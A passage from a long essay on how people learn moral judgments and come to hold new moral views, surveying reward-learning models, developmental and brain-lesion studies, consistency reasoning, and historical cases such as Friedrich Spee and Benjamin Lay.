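A value of −7 is still not a moral view. The boy could learn to avoid a hot stove in the same way, and nobody thinks touching a stove is morally wrong. He might also learn that hitting is bad only when his father is at home.

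### Habits and plans

Psychologists call this kind of learning model-free, because the learner stores a value for the act without representing its outcomes. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* compares the stored values to a look-up table, which is quick to consult but slow to correct when the world changes. A model-based learner represents which acts lead to which outcomes and chooses by working through the possibilities. This takes more effort, but a boy who plans this way can see at once that nobody will scream if he hits a punchbag.

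The psychologist Fiery Cushman has proposed that moral judgment draws on both values attached to acts by habit and values attached to outcomes through planning. In one of his experiments, volunteers imitated violent acts, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter. They knew that nobody would get hurt, but their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else do the same thing. Their bodies seemed to be reacting to the act itself rather than to its expected outcome.

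In *Models of morality*, the neuroscientist Molly Crockett (2013) applies the same distinction to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless somebody acts. In one version, a person on a footbridge can push a large man onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley. In another, the person can use a switch to open a trapdoor under him. The outcomes are the same, but people are much less likely to approve of the push. Philosophers call a judgment consequentialist if it depends only on outcomes, and utilitarian if the aim is the greatest total welfare. They call it deontological if it depends on rules about the act itself, such as a rule against killing.

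On Crockett's account, planning favours killing one man to save five, whether by flipping a switch or by pushing him off a bridge. But children learn that pushing people leads to tears and punishment, so pushing has a bad habitual value, while flipping a switch usually doesn't. Crockett suggests that people can also acquire such values by watching others or imagining what would happen. She adds a third, Pavlovian influence, which is a fixed tendency to hold back when people expect something terrible. The thought of the man's screams may trigger it more strongly when someone has to push him. Her model adds the three values and converts the total into a probability of choosing the act.

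Crockett also tries to explain why people object more to the trapdoor than to diverting the trolley onto a side track where the large man is standing. If each life is worth one point, someone who counted everything would give both acts a value of 5 − 1 = 4. But Crockett suggests that people tend to stop thinking through a plan when it reaches something awful. On the side track, the five survive whether or not anyone is standing there, so a planner who skips over the man's death still counts the five points. In the trapdoor case, the five survive only because the trolley hits him, so a planner who stops at his death never counts those points.

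This theory is ingenious, but Crockett devised it to fit judgments that were already known. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* offers some separate evidence. People who more strongly rejected harming one person to help several also tended to rely more on model-free learning when learning to avoid harming someone else. In this exploratory analysis of 36 people, the correlation was 0.37, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.62, so the real relationship could be strong or almost absent. People may also have to learn which system to trust. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* extends the theory with four experiments on how the results of earlier decisions affect that choice.

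### Other people's points of view

A boy who has learned to hit his sister only when their father is out still needs to learn that hitting is bad for her. Railton thinks he can learn this through the same general processes he uses to learn about the physical world, without an inborn moral faculty.

Railton argues that children build a map of the people around them, similar to the map a rat builds of a maze. When a rat rests after exploring a maze, the cells that represent places in it become active again. They trace routes that include directions the rat never travelled, and begin to construct new short cuts. The rat's brain represents the maze both from the rat's own position and as a layout that stays the same wherever the rat is. The child's map includes a causal model of what leads to what and an evaluative model of how good or bad things are, for other people as well as for the child.

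Such a map is useful because a child can predict other people's behaviour more easily from their aims and feelings than from the child's own. A child who is an adult's favourite today still benefits from noticing the favouritism, because favourites change.

Children use this map to simulate what would happen if somebody did something. Empathy is a simulation of what it would be like for somebody else. When the boy imagines hitting his sister, he can predict her pain and feel bad himself at the prospect. Hitting her then has a negative value for him even if his father will never find out. Railton counts learning as moral when the resulting evaluations are impartial, general, consistent and independent of authority, take account of harm and benefit to everyone affected, and guide what the child thinks and does for their own sake.

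Some of this begins early in life. According to the studies Railton reviews, babies of nine or ten months who see someone in distress are starting to pay attention to that person rather than to their own upset. By twelve months they can tell an adult who is unable to do something from one who is unwilling. Before they are two, they notice whether someone divides rewards equally between other people.

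The most famous evidence is less secure. Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed babies a puppet struggling up a hill. A second puppet helped it up, and a third pushed it back down. The babies then tended to reach for the helper. But when the ManyBabies consortium repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories, with 567 infants in the analysis, about half chose the helper, as they would have by chance. The larger study weakens the claim that babies in their first year already prefer those who help, though it doesn't refute Railton, who has other evidence.

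A person can also model somebody's pain without caring about it, since a torturer needs a good model of his victim. Railton admits that nobody knows which mechanisms make infants respond to harms and benefits to others. The philosopher Patricia Churchland offers part of an answer in *Braintrust* (2011), where she traces human morality to four interlocking brain processes: caring about others, recognising their psychological states, solving problems in a social setting, and learning social practices.

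For example, two sisters may both want the only sledge. Each cares about the other, so she minds when her sister is disappointed, and she can see the disappointment in her sister's face. They solve the problem by taking turns. Their younger cousins can then learn the practice without having to invent it.

Churchland thinks that caring came first. In mammals, the brain systems that make an animal look after itself came to cover its helpless young, with the help of hormones such as oxytocin, and in some species they extended to mates, kin and friends. This explains why a mother minds when her baby is in pain, but it explains less clearly why anyone minds about a stranger. Care for strangers must depend largely on the fourth process, learning social practices. Those practices can also withdraw care, as they did from women accused of witchcraft in 1500.

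### Rules from a few examples

Adults teach children many rules outright, but they rarely say how far a rule extends. A girl whose parents scold her for breaking a vase, tearing a book and snapping a crayon could conclude that she must not damage things. She could also conclude that she must not let things get damaged, which would require her to stop her baby brother from damaging them. All three scoldings fit both rules. Yet people grow up with many rules that forbid them to do something without requiring them to prevent it.

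*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), by Shaun Nichols and colleagues, explains how a child could learn this. It uses Bayesian inference, a method for calculating how far evidence should change a learner's confidence in competing hypotheses. The explanation relies on the size principle, which holds that examples that fit two hypotheses are stronger evidence for the one that covers fewer cases.

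Suppose the narrow rule covers ten kinds of event, all things the girl might do, and the wide rule covers those ten plus another ten in which she lets damage happen. If her parents' scoldings are a random sample of whatever the rule forbids, the probability of these three examples is (1/10)³ under the narrow rule and (1/20)³ under the wide one, so they are eight times as probable under the narrow rule. If she first thought the two rules equally likely, she should now give the narrow rule a probability of 8/9, or about 89 per cent. A single scolding for standing by while her brother pulled over a lamp would rule out the narrow rule.

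Adults seem to reason in roughly this way. When Nichols and colleagues taught people unfamiliar rules through examples, those who saw only examples of somebody doing the forbidden thing tended to think the rule forbade only doing it. Those who also saw examples of somebody letting it happen applied the rule more widely.

The calculation depends on the scoldings being a random sample. If the girl's parents don't notice when she stands by, the lack of scoldings for it is much weaker evidence about the rule. She must also already have both rules in mind to compare them, and Bayes' theorem does not explain how she came to distinguish doing from letting happen. A rule can also be bad even if she infers it soundly from examples. A child in 1500, for instance, could have used the same reasoning to learn whom her neighbours counted as a witch.

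### Changing the brain to change the judgment

If these theories are right, interfering with the brain systems that supply values or represent other minds should alter moral judgments in particular ways. One test came from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes that is important for social emotions. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) compared six patients with damage to both sides of this region with twelve people who had other brain damage and twelve healthy people. The six had largely normal intelligence and knew the usual social and moral rules, but they showed little empathy, embarrassment or guilt.

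Everyone read 50 scenarios and said whether they would do what each one proposed. The patients answered normally on the 18 non-moral scenarios and on the 11 moral ones that people found less upsetting, such as diverting a runaway boxcar. They differed on the 21 "personal" scenarios, such as pushing someone off a bridge. On these, the odds that a patient would say yes were 2.81 times those of a healthy person and 3.30 times those of a person with other brain damage.

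The patients kept some of their moral judgment. In eight of the personal scenarios, all six patients gave the same answer as nearly everyone in the comparison groups. For instance, they said they would not abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. The whole difference came from the other 13 scenarios, which set a terrible act against a great benefit, such as smothering a baby to save several people. In these, the odds ratio rose to 4.70 relative to the healthy group. Koenigs and colleagues concluded that emotion is necessary for normal judgment in this limited set of dilemmas.

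There were only six patients, and they were asked what they would do, not what is right, and people may answer those questions differently. The philosopher Joshua May also points out in *Moral Rationalism on the Brain* that the patients may just have been more willing to accept harm, rather than more concerned about the greater good.

Results from the ultimatum game give some support to that second reading. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. *The role of social cognition in decision making* notes that patients with this damage reject unfair offers more often than other people, which is hard to explain if they simply feel less and calculate more. Koenigs and colleagues attribute the rejections to poorly controlled frustration. But a rejection also costs the other player money, so people less averse to harming others might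 both push the man and reject the offer.

A drug experiment produced the opposite pair of results. In a 2010 study, Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that enhances the effects of the brain chemical serotonin, and compared it with a placebo and another drug. On citalopram, the volunteers were more likely to call harmful acts forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. They were also less likely to reject unfair offers. Crockett's later theory fits the first result, because researchers have linked serotonin to the Pavlovian tendency to hold back. But because citalopram reaches the whole brain, the experiment can't show which part of the brain matters.

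Damage to the hippocampus, which supports memory and the ability to imagine scenes, can also push judgment towards the rules. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports that patients with damage on both sides approved of utilitarian options less often than other people and showed more emotional arousal. Perhaps they could not picture the five people they would be saving, as one would expect if planning depends on simulation.

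People judge acts by intentions as well as outcomes. In a typical research scenario, Grace puts what she thinks is poison into her friend's coffee, but it is sugar and the friend is fine. Most people still condemn Grace, which requires them to represent what she believed. The right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear, is active when people think about other minds. In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial stimulation*, Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) briefly disrupted this region with magnetic pulses through the skull. Eight participants received the pulses before judging the scenarios, and twelve others received them while judging. Participants used a scale from 1 (absolutely forbidden) to 7 (absolutely permissible), according to Live Science's *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation*.

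In both experiments, participants judged failed attempts to do harm as more permissible after stimulation of the right temporo-parietal junction than after stimulation of a control site. The effect was modest. Rebecca Saxe, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the pulses biased people's judgments without completely reversing them. Later studies differ on which judgments change. *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction* (Leloup, Miletich and colleagues, 2016) reports that stimulation sometimes mainly affects judgments of attempted harm and sometimes judgments of accidents. The region probably contributes to moral judgment, but these small experiments don't establish exactly what it contributes.

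*Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain* (Tasoff, 2023) describes a study in which Frederic Hopp, René Weber and colleagues scanned the brains of 64 people while they rated short descriptions of bad behaviour. Some of the behaviour only broke social conventions, such as drinking coffee with a spoon. Other behaviour violated one of the "moral foundations", a set of concerns that some psychologists consider innate and universal, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Judging moral violations of every kind activated a shared network that included the temporoparietal junction, but a computer program could identify which foundation a person was judging from the finer pattern of activity.

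Imaging alone cannot show that any of this activity produced the judgment. Koenigs and colleagues noted of earlier scans that emotional activity might be a cause or a consequence of a moral judgment. The program's success also doesn't show that the foundations are innate. Hopp compares what the program does to telling from brain activity whether someone is looking at a house or a face, and people have to learn what houses are.

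### Is some of it innate?

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children learn to speak from so little evidence that they must be born with part of the structure of grammar. John Mikhail, Marc Hauser and others have proposed something similar for morality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* explains that they think the capacity for moral judgment is innate, along with some limits on what a morality can contain, and that each culture selects its own morality within those limits. People distinguish killing a man as a means from killing him as a side effect, although hardly anyone was taught to. To do this, they must first turn a story about a trolley into a structured description of acts, causes and aims, and Mikhail's theory tries to explain this step. Crockett agrees that the step is needed, but objects that the theory gives no realistic account of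 how the brain then assigns values to the acts and outcomes.

Mahlmann (2023), in *Rights and Moral Cognition*, also argues that people are born with capacities beyond a general ability to learn. He cites the observation that household pets grow up in the same culture as children but don't become moral beings. This shows that children have something pets lack, but it need not be anything specifically moral. Pets also don't learn chess in homes where people play it, and few would conclude from this that humans have an innate faculty for chess. Mahlmann is right, however, that people who think children learn all their morality from society are also making a claim about human nature, which needs evidence like any other.

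Railton replies to nativists that an innate rule against harm would be useless to a baby who could not yet tell harm from help or an accident from an attack. By the time she had learned to make those distinctions, she would have learned much of what the innate rule was supposed to provide. He does think that every learner needs some initial assumptions, and that babies begin by trusting their senses and, to some extent, the adults around them.

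The evidence from different cultures is also compatible with both views. Barrett (2026), in *Morality*, reports that the weight people give to intentions relative to outcomes seems to vary between societies. We would expect a general learner to pick up such differences. A defender of moral grammar can treat the weight of intentions as a setting that differs between cultures, but every added setting makes the theory harder to test. Moral grammar would gain support if children everywhere drew some moral distinction that nothing in their experience could have taught them. Nichols and colleagues have shown how experience could teach at least one candidate, the distinction between doing something and letting it happen.

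### Intuition, emotion and reasoning

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who have sex and take extraordinary precautions against pregnancy. Many condemned the pair, saying a child might have birth defects. When Haidt's team reminded them of the precautions, they didn't change their minds, and some said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but it just was. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. He concluded in 2001 that people usually make moral judgments instantly and find reasons for them afterwards.

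Later critics found that many participants did not believe the siblings would come to no harm, so they did have a reason for their judgment. Reward learning could explain the reactions of those who did believe it. An act keeps its habitual value even when a story removes the consequences that made the act bad, just as Cushman's volunteers reacted to a gun they knew was fake.

Haidt's evidence is about whether people reason consciously. Whether moral judgment depends on emotion is a separate dispute. Sentimentalists, who follow David Hume, hold that it does, in a way that judgments about geography or mathematics do not. They would say an android without feelings could at best borrow its moral judgments from us. Rationalists such as May hold that moral judgment fundamentally depends on inference, which can be fast and unconscious. May would expect an android with goals, general learning abilities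 and other social beings around it to acquire moral judgment.

Psychopaths lack guilt and compassion and often treat people appallingly, which seems to support the sentimentalists. But May points out that psychopaths also have short attention spans, delusions of grandeur and difficulty learning from punishment, so missing emotions alone cannot explain their failings. People who damage the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as adults have trouble with non-moral decisions, including which apples to buy. In recordings of brain waves, people appeared to judge an act immoral slightly before they judged it disgusting. If that is the usual order, disgust is often a result of the moral judgment.

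May makes a strong case that moral judgment does not need emotion more than other kinds of thinking do. His case that it rests on reasoning depends more on what counts as reasoning, and he concedes that neuroscience does not settle whether the unconscious processes behind moral judgment are inference or mere computation. He also accepts that faint positive and negative reactions, which people may not feel, are part of all human thought. His evidence therefore leaves open whether a being with no such reactions could judge anything right or wrong. Studies of brain-damaged patients cannot settle this, because even the six patients Koenigs and colleagues studied had a kind of damage that leaves people able to lose their temper, and so not without emotional reactions.

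## How do people reach moral views that are new to their society?

Children usually come to share the morals of the parents and neighbours they learn from. Yet some people come to condemn what nearly everyone around them accepts, despite having had much the same upbringing. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several ways this could happen, most of which involve noticing that one thing is like another.

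### Treating like cases alike

Consistency reasoning means changing a moral view after finding no relevant difference between two cases one had judged differently. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar proposed a theory of it in *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012). *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo 2019) retells the story they use to illustrate it. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapsed at a family's door, snow-blind and nearly dead. The family began to nurse him, but the Germans would murder them all if they found out. The mother reluctantly decided that they had to hand him over. Then her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Jan's position. The thought of anyone giving up Marius revolted her, and she could see no relevant difference between the two young men, so the family resolved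 to save Jan.

Campbell and Kumar call views like the mother's two practically inconsistent, because they would require incompatible acts if they were about the same case. Her views did not contradict each other logically, since they were about different people.

Paulo uses Peter Singer's argument about famine to show how the process works. Most people's fast, intuitive reaction is that they must save a child drowning in a pond even if it ruins a new suit, but that they may spend money on luxuries when it could have fed a starving child abroad. Thinking more slowly, a person notices that the cases look alike and suggests a difference that might matter, such as distance. If distance doesn't matter intuitively, the inconsistency becomes uncomfortable. She can then give up whichever reaction she finds harder to defend, or suggest another difference and test it with another case. If she says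 that plenty of other people could feed the starving child, Singer adds a crowd of idle bystanders to the pond case, and she has to compare the cases again.

This process can lead someone to a view she was never taught, even if she was taught both of the reactions she began with. The new view is not necessarily an improvement. Marius's mother could have answered that a family in Oslo should give him up. A judge in 1500 who noticed that he tortured suspected witches but not suspected thieves could have become consistent by torturing both. Paulo also points out that the family thought of Jan as a fellow Norwegian, and that Marius's question might have failed if they had considered him an outsider. This is a serious limitation, because many of the moral changes people most want to explain are about outsiders.

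The evidence that people reason like this used to be indirect. Rehren and Blunden (2024) say in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* that Campbell and Kumar relied on three papers about the order in which people read trolley dilemmas. In one of them, people who had first considered pushing a man to his death rated a less direct way of sacrificing one person for five about half a point worse on a seven-point scale. They may have inferred that the two acts were alike, but Rehren and Blunden note other possible explanations, such as the first story changing which causes people noticed in the second.

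*Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports a more direct test. In its largest experiment, 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases and later judged them again. The researchers added up the gaps between each person's paired answers to get an inconsistency score from 0 to 25. The score fell by an average of 23 per cent among people who saw the cases one at a time on both occasions, and by 38 per cent among people who saw each pair together the second time. A third group also had to say whether their first answers were consistent. Their score fell by 48 per cent, but the difference from the second group was not statistically significant.

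People therefore tend to treat like cases alike when the likeness is in front of them, although they left 30 per cent of their inconsistent answers unchanged. But the researchers had chosen the pairs, whereas somebody who challenges her own society has to find the likeness herself or know someone like Marius who will point it out. Other people seem to be good at this. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 814 and 1,623 participants, in which people recognised inconsistency more readily in somebody else's moral judgments than in their own.

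### Seeing a case as something else

Before people can compare two cases, they have to recognize what kind of situation each one is. The philosopher Paul Churchland thinks moral disagreements are usually about this step. In his account, brains store prototypes, or typical examples of kinds of situation, and match new situations to them. Each prototype comes with expectations and a suitable response. A woman who hears screaming next door may match it to an assault and pick up the phone to call the police. If she then hears the same scream three more times, followed by applause, the situation looks like a play rehearsal, and she puts the phone down.

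Churchland uses abortion as his moral example. One side cites an innocent person's right to go on living, and the other cites a woman's right to control her own reproduction. He observes that citing these rules rarely settles the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether an early fetus is a person. Defenders of choice compare it to a recently planted acorn, which is not yet an oak tree, and point out that it has no brain. Their opponents compare it to a newborn baby and ask when the difference between the two is supposed to arise. Each side tries to get the other to see the fetus as an example of something whose moral status they already agree on.

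This helps explain how people can change their minds without adopting a new rule. But it explains changes for the worse just as well, since a propagandist who persuades people to see their neighbours as vermin has also changed the prototype. Churchland hopes that moral understanding can improve through experience, as science does. Experience corrected the woman with the phone because the rehearsal went on and she heard the applause. It is much less clear what observation could show whether an early fetus is a person, when both sides already agree about its cells.

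McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, also treat moral judgment as sorting, but they doubt that people sort by fixed prototypes. They compare moral categories to "things to pack in a suitcase", a category people put together when they need it and frequent travellers learn to put together quickly. In the same way, someone who has often treated hitting as wrong comes to see it as wrong immediately. The judgment still depends on context, so people can see the same deaths as a massacre of innocent civilians in one conversation and as collateral damage in another.

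McHugh and colleagues propose a theory in which moral categories can grow broader as people combine them. A child who learns that hitting people is wrong and that kicking people is wrong may combine the two into "causing harm to people". She may later combine that with what she has learned about animals to get "inflicting harm", which covers acts that nobody ever mentioned to her, possibly including some that her own parents commit. This sequence is a theoretical proposal, and whether it often leads people to reject their society's practices is a separate question.

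### Naming a wrong that had no name

People can treat something as wrong without labeling it. In an example from *Just wrong?*, Sam starts repeating something a colleague told him in confidence. His listener feels uncomfortable, changes the subject, and from then on avoids telling Sam anything sensitive. She has put his gossip in a moral category without saying or even thinking the word "wrong".

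In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes the case of Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the early 1970s. An eminent professor repeatedly touched her against her will. The stress made her ill, and she eventually left her job. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had to explain why she had left and ended up citing personal reasons. The authorities turned her down. She then met other women with similar stories, and together they decided to speak out publicly. They considered several names for their experience, including "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion", before settling on "sexual harassment".

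Wood already knew that the professor had treated her badly. The new term "sexual harassment" let people group his behaviour with what other men had done to other women and distinguish it from flirting, and officials could record it on forms. Before then, neither Wood nor the professor had the concept, but only Wood was harmed by lacking it. Fricker calls her situation a hermeneutical injustice, in which a group cannot make sense of its experience, or explain it to others, because it has had too little say in forming the concepts everyone uses.

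Lacking a concept may affect some people more deeply than it affected Wood. The philosopher Catherine Wilson remarks that many people suffer wrongs in silence because they are afraid to protest or do not realise that anyone is mistreating them. A concept can also mislead people, as "witchcraft" did by linking dead cows, sick children and sudden storms, and it too gave officials a term to write on forms.

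### Friedrich Spee and Benjamin Lay

In 1631, the German Jesuit Friedrich Spee anonymously published *Cautio Criminalis*, an attack on the witch trials. He did not deny that witches existed. He argued that innocent people confessed under torture and were then forced to name accomplices, who were tortured into confessing too, so that the trials seemed to confirm one another. He said that bishops and judges would also confess to witchcraft if they were tortured. He also complained that the courts took everything as a sign of guilt. A bad reputation counted against a woman, but so did a good one, because witches were supposed to pretend to be virtuous.

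This is close to the argument the imaginary machine of 1500 made in its disputation. Spee kept the courts' own rule against killing the innocent and corrected their beliefs about what a confession proves. Another Jesuit, Adam Tanner, had raised similar doubts a few years earlier. Spee's case also rested on a moral judgment. A judge could have granted that torture sometimes convicts the innocent and replied that this was acceptable if it got rid of witches. Spee thought it was better to let guilty people escape than to convict innocent ones, and no fact about torture could establish that by itself.

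Benjamin Lay, an English-born Quaker, kept a shop in Barbados around 1720 and saw how brutally people there treated their slaves. He later moved to Pennsylvania, where many leading Quakers owned slaves. In the late 1730s he published a book that called slave-keepers apostates, and the Philadelphia Quakers disowned him. According to an early biography, he once kept the child of slave-owning neighbours at his home for a day without their knowledge. When the parents came looking in great distress, he told them that the child was safe and that they could now imagine how the parents of the girl they held in slavery felt. Marius raised the same question with his mother, much more gently.

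Lay's neighbours already knew that parents love their children. He wanted them to treat the grief of the enslaved girl's parents as a reason to let her go, as they would have treated their own grief. His fellow Quakers believed that there was something of God in everyone, and a group of them in nearby Germantown had used the golden rule to argue against slavery in 1688. Lay's view had therefore been recorded before, although most of the people he confronted did not hold it.

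The two cases differ in whether learning all the facts would have forced each man's opponents to change their position. A judge who learned that the confessions were worthless would have had to stop burning people or give up his claim to be punishing the guilty. A slave-owner who learned exactly how the girl's parents felt could have gone on owning her without making any factual mistake, and would have changed his mind only if he also cared about how they felt.

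Wilson thinks moral progress requires wider concern and greater factual knowledge, including knowledge of other people's lives. In later work, Campbell and Kumar give facts a central role. In Rehren and Blunden's summary of this work, people tend to reason their way towards equality once they have accurate beliefs about what members of another group are like and how others treat them. One such fact would be that women can do well in high-status jobs. Learning this removes one argument for keeping women out, but it changes the conclusion only for people who already think ability should decide who gets a job.

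New moral views probably come in large part from correcting factual mistakes, since even Lay's view owed something to what he saw in Barbados. Nobody can say how large that part is because, as Rehren and Blunden point out, historical sources do not record who learned the relevant facts, whether those people also changed their moral views, or which change came first.

### Can an argument change what people think and do?

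Experimenters can at least control the order of events. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) tested whether one story could weaken people's belief that, when lives are at stake, one should use "whatever means necessary" to save as many as possible. Most people strongly endorse this principle. In the story, a surgeon could kill one patient and use his organs to save five others, which almost everyone thinks is wrong.

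In the first experiment, 195 people judged six short stories. For about half of them, the last story was the one about the surgeon. Everyone then rated the principle on a sliding scale from 0 to 100. Nobody told them that the story and the principle conflicted. About six hours later, 67 of them rated it again. Of these, the people who had read about the surgeon had rated the principle 0.79 standard deviations lower than the others right after reading, and still rated it 0.59 lower six hours later. These are fairly large effects for a single paragraph of text.

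A second experiment produced the same pattern, though only 117 of the 373 people who began it gave answers the researchers could use. This time, some participants did not rate the principle until after the delay. If one of them were picked at random from those who had read about the surgeon and another from those who had not, the one who had not would give the higher rating about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the story had made no difference. Those who had read the story had apparently revised their belief without anyone asking about it.

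Both experiments came from the same team, and two-thirds of the participants dropped out, though those who left had given similar ratings to those who stayed. It is harder to say what changed in people's views. Horne and colleagues concede that some people may not have thought of killing when they first read "whatever means necessary". For them, the story would have clarified what the principle meant without changing what they believed. The people who did change their minds gave up an abstract principle to keep an ordinary reaction, that surgeons must not murder their patients, whereas Lay was asking people to give up a comfortable reaction because of a principle they professed.

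In a 2020 study, Eric Schwitzgebel, Brad Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,143 university students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. According to Kumar and May's *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, the article on meat argued that eating factory-farmed animals breaks a principle most people accept, that one should not cause pain without a good enough reason. The students also had a 50-minute discussion and could watch a video. Afterwards, 43 per cent of those who had studied the ethics of eating meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others.

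The researchers then examined 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 per cent of the larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45 per cent among students who had studied the ethics of meat and did not change among the rest. The fall of seven percentage points is small, but it reflects what students bought, which most surveys of moral opinion do not measure. The study cannot show that the argument was responsible, because the students also talked to one another and some of them watched the video. The same three researchers published a replication in 2023.

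Arguments have also had weak effects on charitable giving. Kumar and May describe several experiments in which people who read a philosophical argument for giving pledged slightly more of a possible bonus to charity than people who read nothing or something irrelevant. All of these effects are much smaller than the change in moral views when a society gives up slavery. Small changes might add up if people reasoned about the same question repeatedly and each change lasted, but Rehren and Blunden knew of no research that followed people for long enough to find out.

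### How a private view becomes a shared one

Most people who now condemn slavery did not reach that view through their own reasoning. Rehren and Blunden distinguish two ways moral reasoning could change a society. It could do so directly, if large numbers of people reason their way to the new view, or indirectly, if a few people do and the rest follow for other reasons, such as law, social pressure or the prestige of those few.

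The Pennsylvania Quakers look like a mixture of the two. In 1758 their Yearly Meeting, which set the rules for members, agreed to discipline those who bought or sold slaves, and by 1776 it was requiring members to free the slaves they owned. Some had changed their minds after years of patient visits from John Woolman, a Quaker who was more polite than Lay. Others presumably freed their slaves to avoid expulsion from their community. Their children then grew up among people who owned no slaves and could learn in the ordinary way that slavery was wrong.

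In a 2014 lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that "pure moral argument" is not enough to change a society. People who have power over others tend to reason in their own favour, and they rarely have to listen to those they harm. Petitions, boycotts and revolts make the harm hard to ignore. Anderson also stresses experiments in living, in which people learn what a different arrangement is like by trying it. Defenders of slavery had warned that freed people would massacre their former owners. When Britain freed the slaves in its Caribbean colonies in the 1830s, no massacre followed, so anyone who had sincerely relied on that warning lost a reason for keeping people enslaved.

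Other philosophers give argument an even smaller role. Kwame Anthony Appiah points out that the arguments against slavery, duelling and footbinding were well known long before these practices ended. Nigel Pleasants thinks that abolition depended heavily on wage labour being available as an alternative. Kumar and May reply that people often consider alternatives as part of their moral reasoning. For example, someone who thinks factory farming is cruel but cannot imagine dinner without meat has an objection to the argument against eating meat, and a meal at a good vegetarian restaurant removes that objection. Appiah's observation shows only that the arguments did not work quickly, and Kumar and May accept that moral arguments can take years to have an effect.

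Kumar and May also think that people treat what others do as evidence. In one study, customers waiting in line at a Stanford café read either that 30 per cent of Americans make an effort to eat less meat or that 30 per cent are starting to. The second group ordered slightly more meatless meals. This effect can help a minority view spread, because learning that the view is growing can persuade people even while most still reject it. But Kumar and May admit that it is often unclear whether people in such studies are learning from others or merely conforming.

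The rapid growth in acceptance of gay people is their main recent example. They cite research showing that anti-gay bias fell by a third in about a decade, and suggest that many straight people learned that a friend or relative was gay, saw nothing wrong with that person, and inferred that there was nothing wrong with gay strangers either. This would be consistency reasoning on a large scale. Rehren and Blunden object that contact between groups seems to reduce prejudice mainly by making people less anxious and more sympathetic, and less by giving them knowledge to reason from. The causation may also run the other way, because gay people may wait to come out to friends and relatives until those people's attitudes have softened.

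### Are moral innovators only rationalising?

A sceptic could accept all these stories and still say that the reasoning in them didn't produce the new moral views. On this account, Lay hated what he had seen in Barbados, Marius liked Jan, and each found an argument for what he already felt. We would expect this if Haidt is right that people usually judge first and look for reasons later.

Self-interest is a poor explanation of Lay, who lost his place among the Quakers because of his view. It may better explain some of his allies, since employers who paid wages stood to gain if their competitors lost their slaves. Feelings are harder to rule out. Kumar and May cite experiments in which researchers exposed people to a foul smell or a bitter drink to see whether disgust would make their moral judgments harsher. Together, the published and unpublished studies found at most a tiny effect. This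 suggests that feelings unrelated to the issue being judged have little influence on moral judgments. But Lay's horror was a response to people being beaten and starved, which is also the reason he would have given for opposing slavery.

The sceptic can also point to professional ethicists. According to the studies that Kumar and May review, ethicists are no more likely than comparable people to vote, return library books, answer students' emails or give to charity. Eating meat is the one clear exception. Kumar and May reply that ethicists mostly study public policy and that nobody should expect their reasoning to affect whether they return library books. That seems fair, but the reply is less convincing for charity, which ethicists have been arguing about since Singer's 1972 example of a child drowning in a pond.

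Kumar and May concede that general principles are easy to abuse, because people can interpret them loosely or choose whichever one suits them. Consistency reasoning has a similar weakness, since someone who wants to keep a slave can always look for another difference between the slave and his own daughter. Other people make such inconsistencies harder to explain away. Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a Kansas congregation known for picketing military funerals with hateful signs. For years she defended its views on Twitter against opponents equally determined to defend theirs. Some of them became her friends and kept pointing out inconsistencies in her beliefs, and in 2012 she left the church. She says she might never have changed her mind without the arguments, but would not have listened to them from unkind people, so the friendships may have contributed too.

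Someone who is rationalising would normally stop once they had justified what they wanted. Lay could have expressed his horror at the beatings in Barbados by condemning only the men who carried them out, but he also refused to use anything that slaves had produced, including sugar, and made many of his own clothes. Eating sugar in Pennsylvania does not look or feel like beating anyone, so he had to think about where the sugar came from to see the connection.

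## What would a full physical account of a new moral view contain?

Nobody has produced a complete physical explanation of any new moral view. Benjamin Lay, for example, connected the sugar on his neighbours' tables with the beatings he had seen in Barbados, but we can no longer examine his brain. Still, enough parts of an explanation exist to assemble a rough account and see where it is weak.

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that a system that processes information must be explained at three levels. One of his examples was a cash register. At the level of the problem, it adds prices, because buying two things together should cost as much as buying them separately. At the level of procedure, it adds the digits from the right and carries. At the physical level, it does this with gears or circuits. A complete description of the gears would not explain why the shop wanted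 a machine that adds.

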